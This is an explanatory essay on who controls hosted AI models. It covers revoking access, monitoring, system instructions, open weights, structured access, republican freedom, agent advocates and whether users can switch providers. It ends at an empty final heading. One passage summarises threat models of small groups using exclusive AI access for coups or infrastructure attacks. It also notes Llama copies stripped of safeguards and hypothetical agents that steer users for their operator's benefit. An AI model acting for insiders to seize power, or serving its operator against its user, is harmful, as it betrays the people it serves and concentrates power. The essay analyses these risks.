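# Hosted AI access and the distribution of power

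## What the provider of a hosted AI model controls

Most people who use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do not have their own copy of the model. They use a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by its provider or a cloud company and is accessed over the internet. The provider is the company that decides who may use the model and on what terms. It is usually also the developer, as OpenAI is for the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT.

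The provider of a hosted AI model can revoke a user's access, monitor use, change the model and set the terms. Some developers give up most of these powers by publishing their models for others to download and run. People disagree about whether hosted access spreads power among users or only spreads the use of a tool that the provider controls.

The core of a model is its weights, the numerical values that determine how it turns a prompt into a response (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024, *Open-Access AI*). Training is the expensive process that sets those values, and inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough machine can do inference, and everyone else has to send a request to someone who can. People send these requests through a chat app or website, while software sends them through an application programming interface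 (API), a channel for requests and answers between programs. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

Open weights are weights that a developer has published, sometimes while keeping the training data and code private. They allow users to self-host a model, which means running it on hardware they own or rent, without the developer's participation. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on the user's own machines, from managed hosting, where another organisation manages the infrastructure. Users cannot host closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, because the developers do not release the weights.

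### One request, there and back

When a tax adviser pastes a client's letter into a chat app and asks for a draft reply, the app encrypts the letter and sends it to the provider's servers with a credential that identifies the account. Encryption protects the letter in transit, but the provider's machines normally decrypt it on arrival because the model needs the plain text to compute an answer.

The server first checks whether the account is in good standing and has allowance left, and often which country the request comes from. The provider can revoke access at this step without touching the adviser's computer, because changing one database entry stops every later request.

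An input filter, often a smaller model built for the purpose, then scans the letter for anything forbidden by the acceptable use policy, the provider's rules on what people may do with the model. The provider also enforces this policy by banning accounts and training the model to refuse certain requests. The filter can apply the policy only by inspecting what the adviser wrote, so setting terms and monitoring use are hard to separate at this stage.

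Next the provider's software picks a model version. The adviser sees a model name on the screen, but the provider decides which weights that name refers to. Some services choose a model separately for each request. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said that the company's assistant Copilot can select a model automatically for routine requests, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. A provider can also change the weights from one week to the next while keeping the same name. A change in behaviour under an unchanged name is called model drift.

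The provider places its own text, called the system instructions, before the letter. These instructions may set the tone, rule out subjects or list the tools the model can use. The adviser usually does not see them. The provider can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model, so they are one of the easiest ways to change how it behaves.

The model then runs inference, producing the draft piece by piece. An output filter checks the draft before or while it is sent back, and may cut it short or replace it with a refusal. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide such layers and so distort people's view of how well the model performs. An adviser who gets a thin answer about offshore trusts cannot tell whether the model is weak on trusts, was instructed to be brief, or had a paragraph removed by a filter.

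The servers also log the account and time of each request, and usually the input and output. How long the provider keeps the logs and who may read them depend on the contract and the law. The provider can use the logs to bill customers, trace faults, look for abuse that the filters missed, and study an account's use over months rather than one message at a time.

Providers order these steps differently, and some skip steps, but the letter always passes through machines that the adviser does not control.

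### Who holds which power

The chat app is one arrangement among several. The table compares six of them.

| Arrangement | Revoke access | Monitor use | Change the model | Set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Provider | Provider | Provider, including the system instructions | Provider |
| API | Provider; a firm that builds a product on the API can also cut off its own customers | Provider, and that firm | Provider; the firm picks among the versions on offer and adds its own instructions | Provider, and the firm towards its customers |
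| Closed model on a third-party cloud | Cloud company; also the developer, by withdrawing the model | Cloud company; also the developer where the contract allows | Developer makes the versions; cloud company offers them | Cloud company and developer |
| Open weights hosted by another firm | Hosting firm, for its own service only | Hosting firm | Hosting firm, for the copy it runs | Hosting firm; also the developer, through the licence |
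| Self-hosted open weights | Nobody outside, on owned hardware; the cloud company, on rented hardware | Nobody outside, on owned hardware; the cloud company has some view of rented hardware | User | Developer, through the licence, with little means of enforcing it |
| Model trained by its user | As for self-hosted open weights | As for self-hosted open weights | User, who can also rebuild it from the data | User |

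A third-party cloud divides the powers between two companies. Either can end the service, so the customer must satisfy both.

A firm that hosts open weights has much the same control over the requests it serves as the provider of a closed model. It can log and filter them, and ban the customer. It can also compress the weights to reduce the computing power they need. Solaiman and colleagues note that compression can worsen performance, so two hosts may serve somewhat different models under one name. Customers can switch providers more easily than they could with a closed model, because a rival host can offer the same weights.

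When users host a model themselves, the provider loses most of these powers. Solaiman and colleagues credit local hosting with stable access to one fixed version and no external dependencies, but warn that malicious users can work unobserved. The hardware needed to run the largest models remains a real barrier. The developer's terms also still formally apply. Nobel and colleagues found that the licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, lists forbidden uses and bars any company with more than 700 million monthly users. People have nonetheless made versions of Llama without its safeguards, such as "badLlama", plausibly in breach of that licence. Meta can sue over such copies but cannot disable them.

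Self-hosting leaves one dependence that the table does not show. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it. Nobel and colleagues argue that this person therefore still depends on the original developer for any substantial successor.

Training one's own model removes even this. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models from scratch at the University of Waterloo, doing most of the work on at most a handful of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if every upstream step, including data and code, is public and free of proprietary dependencies. A model fine-tuned from another developer's open weights does not qualify if the original training data is secret. But the Waterloo models only score how well a document matches a search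 query, and the team disclaims any attempt to compete with the leading laboratories on general-purpose models. A university group can therefore reach the last row of the table for small tools, but very few organisations can do so for anything like ChatGPT.

Some companies buy something in between. Althoff's example, as MarketBeat reports it, was a model trained on aircraft repair codes and maintenance information for Alaska Airlines, which owns the resulting weights as intellectual property. Ownership gives the airline a legal claim to the weights, but the airline is independent of its host only if it can take them and run them elsewhere.

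### Where the question arises

The question of who holds these powers arises from a debate about what kind of AI to build. Some people propose using AI to strengthen many humans instead of building autonomous AI that acts in their place. Critics answer that this may concentrate power, because the people who gain most could be the few who get the best tools first or who control everyone else's. Proponents reply that the tools will be widely distributed. Providers make similar promises. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* presents new investment as a way to bring frontier AI to "more people, more businesses, and more communities worldwide".

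That reply works only if wide use counts as dispersal of power, which is not obvious. Power is dispersed, in the sense used here, when many actors can use AI for their own ends and no single actor can stop them at will. Suppose a billion people each have a capable assistant, but one company can withdraw any of these assistants, monitor them all and change how they answer. Each person can do more than before, but might not be able to do it against the company's wishes.

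Much then depends on what "at will" means. A provider is restrained to some extent because cutting off customers on a whim would lose it revenue, break contracts and send people to its rivals. The restraint is much weaker when the provider, or a government pressuring it, wants to act against a few hundred people whose business the provider would hardly miss.

### What "diffusion" can mean

People on both sides say they want AI to diffuse, which can refer to at least three things. The first is how many people use it. The second is whether they can decide what it does, for whom and within what limits. The third is whether they can keep it working in the same form, even if the company behind it no longer agrees.

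A user can have one of these without the others. A firm can use OpenAI's API to fine-tune a model, or train it further on the firm's own examples. Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI restricted what material firms could use, required the data to sit on its servers and kept the weights. Such a firm can direct the model within limits but cannot keep it. A hobbyist running an old open-weight model on a laptop can keep it for as long as the laptop works, but the model falls further behind the leading ones every month.

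Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from access because a model may be free to download but unusable for people who lack the hardware or skill to run it.

Control of AI and its spread can appear as separate aims, even at a company that sells hosted AI. Closing his announcements in November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed "a firm's control of its own intelligence" separately from trust in technology "that gets broadly diffused", according to NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026).

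### What adoption figures count

Common measures of AI adoption count users and capture little else. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, as reported in ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). OpenAI's count was 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The same article, citing Bloomberg, gives more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, including both individual subscriptions and business seats. On those numbers, roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing.

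Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing these figures with OpenAI's weekly one, because a monthly count includes people who use a service too rarely to appear in a weekly count. The counts presumably also overlap, since many people use more than one service.

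OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion users also doesn't measure how many of them the company could cut off, which is a more serious problem for assessing its power.

National figures have this limit too. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute publishes an index of AI diffusion, which its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. In the second quarter of 2026 the index was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. Microsoft estimates these shares from usage data on over a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn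 käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that the index does not yet cover every new service, and that a broader version should raise China's figure in particular.

A country can lead in AI use without controlling the AI it uses. The United Arab Emirates tops the ranking with 73.3%. According to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026), part of the push behind that lead was giving 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi access to Microsoft Copilot. Each employee who uses Copilot raises the national score, but Microsoft, an American company, keeps the provider's powers over it. The United States ranks only 21st, as ETN notes. But it leads the technology's development by many measures and would presumably rank above the UAE in control.

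Microsoft's definition does not distinguish someone who runs a downloaded model at home from someone who opens a chat app. User counts matter because a tool cannot disperse power if nobody uses it, but they cannot show whether hosted access disperses power. Measuring the ability to direct or keep AI would take different data, such as the share of use that runs on model weights users hold themselves, or the time an organisation would need to move its work to another model after being cut off.

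People disagree about what should follow from the provider's control. Defenders of hosted access say it brings AI's benefits to nearly everyone while letting the provider stop dangerous uses. Proponents call this approach structured access. Critics say that people who need a provider's permission to use AI are dependent on that provider, however many people have access. Advocates of open weights argue that power disperses only when people can run models that no provider can take back. Others would keep the models on providers' servers but constrain the providers, either with legal duties or with technical designs that prevent them from exercising some of their powers.

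## The case for spreading AI through hosted access

Structured access gives people controlled use of a model through an interface while the developer keeps the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. Under this approach, the developer has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting round the limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Both jobs are easier when the model runs in the cloud, because users who never hold the weights cannot alter them.

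Hosted access was originally a safety measure, meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe ones in use. OpenAI has since added a claim about power. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He writes that OpenAI's goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...".

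Put together, the safety claim and the claim about wide access make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value of AI comes from using it.
2. Hosting lets a person without capital use a frontier model, one of the most capable available, at low cost.
3. A host can repair a model, return it to an earlier version or withdraw it.
4. Nobody can do any of this to weights that are already public.
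5. So hosted access spreads the benefit of AI and keeps mistakes reversible.

### Value from use

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Households gained light, pumps and refrigeration without having to own a power station. On this view, a model is worth little until someone uses it, for example to understand a medical bill or start a business, so a policy for spreading AI should aim to get people using it.

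Possessing a model has some value beyond being able to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that people who run a model on their own devices can keep sensitive data off other companies' servers, and that researchers can study open weights more closely. But the argument depends only on most of the value coming from use, which is plausible for someone who wants help with a letter.

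### What a month of hosted AI costs

The standard plans of the three best-known services cost almost the same. Quick Online Tips' *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini Plans Compared* (2026) lists monthly US prices on 1 November 2026 of $20 for ChatGPT Plus, $20 for Anthropic's Claude Pro and $19.99 for Google AI Pro. All three companies also had a free plan. OpenAI sold a budget plan, ChatGPT Go, for $8 and might show its subscribers adverts. ChatGPT Go normally costs 399 rupees in India, well below the American price, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

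Suppose a tax adviser in the United States subscribes to ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month before tax and makes 15 requests on each of 22 working days. That is 330 requests a month at about six cents each, or $240 a year. Heavier use does not automatically raise the bill, because OpenAI limits use with an allowance. From December 2026, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex draw on the same allowance, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI slår ihop Chat och Work*, but subscribers can keep using a model called Instant after the allowance runs out.

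Hosting is this cheap because customers share the costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If 100 million customers split a development cost of $500 million, for example, each would pay $5. Customers also share the processors, which would sit idle for most of the day if the adviser owned them.

The $20 plans do not always include a company's best model. Anthropic reserved its top model for plans costing $100 or more, according to Quick Online Tips. Defenders of hosted access can answer that expensive features soon get cheaper. In September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working in the background between conversations, for customers paying $100 a month. By early December it was bringing them to the $20 plan in the United States and Europe, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature*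 reports.

Hosted use is cheap at present, but the provider decides how long it stays cheap. OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan from 30 October and kept the price the same, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the lower allowance to "our increasingly efficient models", so subscribers may have lost less than half of the work they could get done, but they had no say in the change.

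Low prices are also a weaker argument for keeping weights private than they appear, because a firm that hosts open weights for many customers spreads the cost of its processors in the same way. Low subscription prices are a reason to prefer hosting over self-hosting, but not a reason for the developer to be the only host. Defenders of private weights rely on reversibility to make that case.

### Why defenders value reversibility

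If a widely used hosted model turns out to give wrong medicine doses for small children, the provider can add an instruction or a filter the same day. It can also point the model's name back to an earlier version that got the doses right, or switch the model off until engineers find the fault. Parents and clinics get the correction without having to hear about the problem or install anything.

With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but every clinic that runs a copy has to learn of it and choose to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt such updates, and that no one can roll back every copy. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. This stops many casual users, but determined ones can find a copy that someone else has stored or posted.

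Some copies of a model can still be corrected after its weights are published. A firm that hosts the model can fix the copy it serves, and careful users will update theirs. But the developer can no longer make a correction reach everyone.

Toh and Jain add that people rarely leave published weights unchanged. They fine-tune a model, merge it with others, compress it or connect it to tools, and then publish the result for someone else to modify. A safety test of the original model is little evidence of how safe the modified versions are, and nobody has to test those before use. People can also misuse a hosted model's fine-tuning service, but the provider can detect the attempt and revoke access.

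Hosting a model is also easier to reverse than publishing its weights, because a developer can publish later but cannot take published weights back. For example, OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and did so in 2019. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. The mistake delayed the release, but if the danger had been real and the weights already public, OpenAI could not have corrected the error. Delay also disadvantages people who could have used the weights, so the fact that publication is irreversible favours waiting only where the possible harm is large.

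Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it, and it prevents further use only if the weights have not been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### How much to keep behind an interface

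Few defenders of hosted access want every model to be hosted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the decision to publish a model's weights on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context, rather than on ideology or precedent. Toh and Jain, writing for the SAFE AI Foundation, go further and propose a rule for access to every AI system.

They let *X* stand for how widely people can obtain a system, from 0 (nobody can) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). *X* may not exceed a ceiling, *B*, which depends on four things:

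*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

The ceiling falls as the system's capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*) and the stakes of the field where it is used (*D*) increase, and rises with demonstrated safety (*S*). An evaluation body would place each system in one of three tiers, based on whichever of the four measures gives the highest tier, so a developer could not get a powerful agent into the lowest tier by calling it a school tutor.

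Systems in the lowest tier, meant for learning, could have open weights and be used anonymously. The middle tier would serve research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that get stricter as systems become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the top tier, for systems at or near the frontier, and every use would be logged.

That last restriction conflicts with the promise of cheap frontier AI for everyone. Under a strict version of the plan, the tax adviser could not buy a frontier model at any price and would have to use a weaker one. OpenAI's case for hosting depends on nearly everyone having access, while Toh and Jain's depends on being able to refuse it, so the two would let very different people use the best models.

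### Four senses of democratising AI

Providers often describe wide access as democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. These goals can conflict. For example, if the public voted against publishing a model's weights, more people would have a say in how AI is governed, but fewer would be able to develop it.

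Hosted access clearly lets more people use AI, including those who could not run a downloaded model. It also allows some development, since firms can build products on an API, but only within the provider's limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open weights let developers adapt models to minority languages that have few resources. A community that relies on hosted access may have no comparable remedy if the provider neglects its language.

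The argument gives little reason to think that hosted access spreads AI's profits. An adviser who saves ten hours a month for $20 gets good value, but the $20 goes to the provider and doesn't buy a share of its earnings. Altman himself writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates.

Hosted access by itself gives users no say in governance. The adviser pays for ChatGPT but has no vote on its system instructions or acceptable use policy. In his principles, Altman treats this as a separate task, "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", and calls for democratic processes so that AI laboratories do not make the key decisions alone. Seger and colleagues give governance the leading role because someone has to settle conflicts between the other three goals. They also warn against confusing democratisation with accessibility.

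### From benefit to power

Defenders still have good reason to think that wide use disperses some power. If only the laboratories could use advanced AI, only they would gain the abilities it provides. Hosted access narrows that gap. A tenants' group can have a model go through a 300-page planning file, where previously only the landlord could afford to have lawyers read it. Some gains also last after the access ends. If a provider closes someone's account, the business they started with the model's help still exists.

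But dispersal also requires that no single actor can cut off people's access at will. The argument for hosting does not establish this, and its premise that access can be withdrawn makes it harder to establish. A provider that can withdraw a dangerous model from everyone can do the same with any model it hosts, and the mechanism it uses to block a poisoner's account can also block a journalist's.

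Some of the people most worried about AI's dangers accept this drawback. Toh and Jain concede that restricting access to frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but warns that some could enable serious misuse. A defender of hosted access can consistently hold that it is safer and that it leaves power more concentrated.

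Defenders who claim that hosting also disperses power have to identify something that restrains the provider. Competition might do so, because an adviser whom OpenAI bans can switch to Anthropic or Google for about the same $20, provided that their models are good enough, moving is easy and they do not ban the same people. Critics doubt that competition restrains providers much.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that Altman's statement leaves out competing providers, and that its focus on giving people access lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a vehicle for decentralisation. That is a fair objection to the statement, but six weeks later Altman and Pachocki mentioned "open ecosystems" and "public oversight", and proposed an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed. Such a body might restrain OpenAI's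 research, but it would not help a customer whose account OpenAI had closed.

Binding terms would help that customer more directly. A contract or law could require the provider to give notice and reasons before cutting someone off, and to allow an appeal. OpenAI's principles are not binding. Altman says the company may revise them and can imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience". He promises to be open about such changes, but users could not refuse them. Even binding terms would need an exception for emergencies so that the provider could act quickly against a real danger. How well the terms protected users would then depend on who decides what counts as an emergency.

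Public oversight could take that decision away from the provider. Toh and Jain propose that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body assign the tiers, which would remove the provider's commercial interest. This does not by itself disperse power, because one public body could then decide for everybody. Users would also need protection against that body, such as courts that can overrule it.

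These safeguards can make recall slower or less complete. If five independent companies host comparable models, a dangerous capability is withdrawn only if all five act or an order binds them all. If a provider must hear an appeal before closing an account, a dangerous user may keep access for longer. A defender of hosted access who wants both reversibility and dispersed power therefore has to say which withdrawals a provider may make alone and which need someone else's consent.

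## The case that use without control is dependence

Critics of hosted access argue that users lack power if the provider can cut them off at will, even if it never does. On this view, a tax adviser might use ChatGPT for ten years without interruption and still depend on OpenAI's permission for every letter she writes with it.

### The kindly master

The argument draws on what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls republican freedom, after a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American Revolution. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares this account with two rivals. Thomas Hobbes thought a choice was unfree only when an obstacle stopped people from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He therefore required every option to be an open door, including doors that nobody wants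 to use. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, because people then pass through only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Pettit calls freedom from such a doorkeeper non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The classic example is a slave whose kindly master never forbids anything. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master's goodwill lasts. Pettit sees the same relation where the law lets an employer dismiss staff at will. In an interview with Persuasion, he gave the example of the British Parliament, which repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained about the declaration even though they no longer paid the tax.

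In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes independence from another person's will from self-sufficiency, which is independence from all contingencies. He does not ask for self-sufficiency, since nobody controls everything they depend on. A storm that takes a data centre offline for a day stops the adviser from working but does not put her in anyone's power. A company that can close her account has power over her even if it never does so.

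Pettit identifies three ways to interfere with a choice, all of which are open to a provider. It can remove an option by closing an account. It can attach a cost to an option, for example by charging more for the same work. It can also mislead people about their options, for example through hidden system instructions. Deception is the hardest to resist, because users who do not know about the interference have no reason to complain or leave.

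Being able to interfere with someone cannot be enough to dominate them, because any passer-by can trip a stranger in the street. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how easily and safely one party can interfere with another. Someone who trips a stranger risks arrest, but a provider that closes one $20 account risks very little unless a contract, a law or a competitor increases that risk.

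It also matters how important the choice is. Pettit wants protection for basic liberties such as speech and changing jobs, and leaves each society to draw up its own list in light of its technology. Losing help with birthday poems would hardly make anyone less free, but an adviser who lost a tool that all her competitors use might lose her living. Pettit's practical criterion is the "eyeball test", which says that free people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A journalist who hesitates, with good reason, to use ChatGPT for an investigation of OpenAI fails that test.

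### Appliances that stay on a lead

Pettit's examples are people with power over other people. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, explains how a product can create a similar relation between buyer and seller. A toaster stays the same after its maker sells it. A tethered appliance, such as a TiVo video recorder, stays connected to its maker, who can alter it years later and is usually the only one who can. Zittrain describes such devices as "rented instead of owned", even when the customer has paid in full.

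Zittrain argues that somebody else may force a seller to make changes that customers hate, even though most updates are improvements and the seller has little reason to make such changes itself. In 2004 TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, for infringing its patents, and won. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes already in customers' homes. EchoStar only had to put a different update on its server, because the boxes regularly contacted it for new software. EchoStar appealed, and when Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold and recording had not been disabled on any box. But the case showed that people with a tethered product depend on its seller and on anyone who can give the seller orders.

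Software that runs as a service creates the same dependence. Google gave each developer who built on its maps a key, and reserved the right to revoke it at any time for any reason. Zittrain called software built on such an interface much more precarious than software written for a PC, where users could keep running Windows whether or not Microsoft wanted them to. A firm that builds on an AI company's API is in the same position as those map developers.

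David Post, responding to an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that 400 million open PCs do not become less useful when people also buy 500 million locked-down TiVos. Likewise, using ChatGPT does not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Zittrain replied that people's habits would change: once they did their writing and email through a browser, they would have less reason to buy a machine that can run any program, and their data would be in a form that other software could not read. Shops still sell computers that run whatever the owner installs, so the wholesale loss he feared has not happened. His point about data has held up better, and it matters more for AI that stores information about its users.

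### Agents that work for someone else

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, which gives the provider more to control. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which act for the company that runs them, from agent advocates, which represent their users and have no competing obligations, much as a lawyer represents a client. An agent advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

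If the adviser asks a platform agent to book a hotel near a client, the agent could favour hotels that pay its operator a commission. Today she can compare prices on a few other sites. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to check less as they hand over more errands, which would give the operator more control over what they buy. The operator would also learn far more about her than a search engine does, and could use that knowledge to influence her individually. It could also build rules into the agent that prevent conduct it dislikes, whereas a website can often only punish people afterwards.

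Leaving also becomes harder over time. An agent that someone has used for years has information about how she writes, which clients she puts off and what she will pay for a room. A new agent lacks this information, so the old one serves her better even if the new one runs on an equally good model. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations. They give no figures on how often people switch, so the size of this effect is an open question. The effect would shrink if users could take their history with them, and Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply data portability rules to agents from the start.

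They also doubt that an advocate could safely depend on a closed model, because its developer might later build a rival platform. They therefore regard open weights as "likely essential". They concede that many people will prefer the convenience of a platform agent, that a firm selling advocates might change sides, and that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. An advocate on the user's own computer could still serve her badly, though its maker could not switch it off.

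### When a few people no longer need the rest

The worry so far has been about one user and one company, but *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) examines why powerful institutions treat ordinary people well. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Some oil states neglect their citizens because their wealth comes from oil instead. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people do, would put every government and large company in the position of those oil states. Its remedies include spreading AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions.

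If this argument is right, hosted access becomes less secure as AI improves. A provider that earns most of its money from a few heavily automated companies loses little revenue by dropping the adviser. But the comparison with oil also allows for better outcomes. Norway has a great deal of oil and looks after its citizens well, so institutions that are strong before the wealth arrives may survive it. The prediction also depends on AI replacing most human work, so it is a weaker guide to how providers will behave while they still compete for subscribers.

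*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with AI that others lack. People who seize a country have always needed many soldiers to obey them and many officials to keep the offices running, and any of these helpers can refuse or warn the public. AI able to do their work would remove the need for them, and with it a check on power. Zittrain made a more modest version of this point, writing that police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while control through tethered devices requires far fewer people.

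Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access as one route to a coup. The heads of an AI company, or officials with authority over it, might have a model well ahead of anything on sale. They could run many copies to plan, hack and design weapons, and their opponents would have nothing comparable for defence. As one remedy, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing advanced capabilities among several independent parties.

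The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to the model for defence. The post argues that Mythos lets a small group attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. Giving the model first to the companies that run such infrastructure may make the attacks harder, but it also gives a few organisations a tool that everyone else lacks.

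Wide hosted access partly answers this worry, because a group's advantage shrinks when millions of people can use the same model. But this works only if the public version is about as good as the one insiders use and stays available during the crisis. A group that controlled the provider could cut off its opponents first. No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace whole staffs.

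### Can users simply leave?

The main objection to calling hosted access dependence is that users can leave. The adviser can cancel ChatGPT this afternoon and subscribe to a rival, whereas a slave cannot leave even a kindly master. This protection does not rely on OpenAI's goodwill, since OpenAI would lose her money. Large customers can also negotiate contracts that entitle them to notice or damages, and a well-publicised case of arbitrary treatment would give thousands of firms a reason not to build on that provider. In Pettit's terms, all of this makes interference more costly for the provider, and good alternatives make it less harmful to the user.

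The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how leaving disciplines an organisation. People unhappy with a firm can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The two can support each other, since a complaint carries more weight from someone who could go elsewhere. Users of hosted AI have little formal voice, so their protection depends mostly on being able to leave.

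Hirschman also showed how exit can fail among competing firms. If all of them have the same fault, each loses unhappy customers but gains unhappy customers from the others. Revenue stays level, so no firm has a reason to fix the fault. If three AI providers all refused lawful questions about drug doses, frustrated nurses could switch between them for years and still be refused.

Changes in market share suggest real competition between providers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's reached 32%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution, but such a large change would be unlikely if business customers were unable to switch providers.

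The same survey found much less switching by individual customers. Only 11% of respondents had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Shares can move this much without many departures if new customers and new projects go to a different company. Customers may stay because leaving is hard, or because providers, knowing they could leave, keep them content.

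Many firms already use several providers' models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Firms often chose different models for different jobs, such as code and writing. Such a firm has accounts with several providers but may have no tested replacement for any one of them. The survey also found that agents were making it harder to switch models, because firms adjust long chains of instructions to suit a particular one.

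### Why three providers may not be three protections

Even easy switching helps only while some provider will still serve the user. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a firm can use any of three providers, and each has a 2% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the three decide independently, the chance that all three cut it off in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 125,000.

If there is also a 1% chance each year of a single order that binds all three providers, the firm's total risk of losing everything is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008, or about 1%. The second term is the chance that no order comes but all three cut the firm off anyway.

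| Providers the firm can use | Risk of losing all access, separate decisions only | Risk with a 1% chance of a common order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2.98% |
| Two | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Three | 0.0008% | 1.0008% |

A second provider cuts the firm's risk by almost two-thirds even with the common order, so exit is well worth having. A third adds almost no further protection, and ten more would not bring the risk below 1%, because exit protects only against providers' separate decisions, not against a cause they share.

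A government order is the clearest shared cause, but three providers might also rent computers from the same cloud company, tighten their rules in the same week after a scandal, or rely on the same outside list of suspicious customers. In each case, if one provider rejects a user, the next is more likely to do the same.

The firm can reduce its exposure by choosing alternatives that do not share the same weak point. Zittrain observed that with tethered devices, differences between governments would be the main protection against mistaken bans, because one country might permit what another had deleted. A provider under a foreign government can therefore protect the firm better than a third domestic one, although that government may issue orders of its own. A model that runs on the firm's own machines does not depend on any provider's continued service.

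### Evidence that would show exit works

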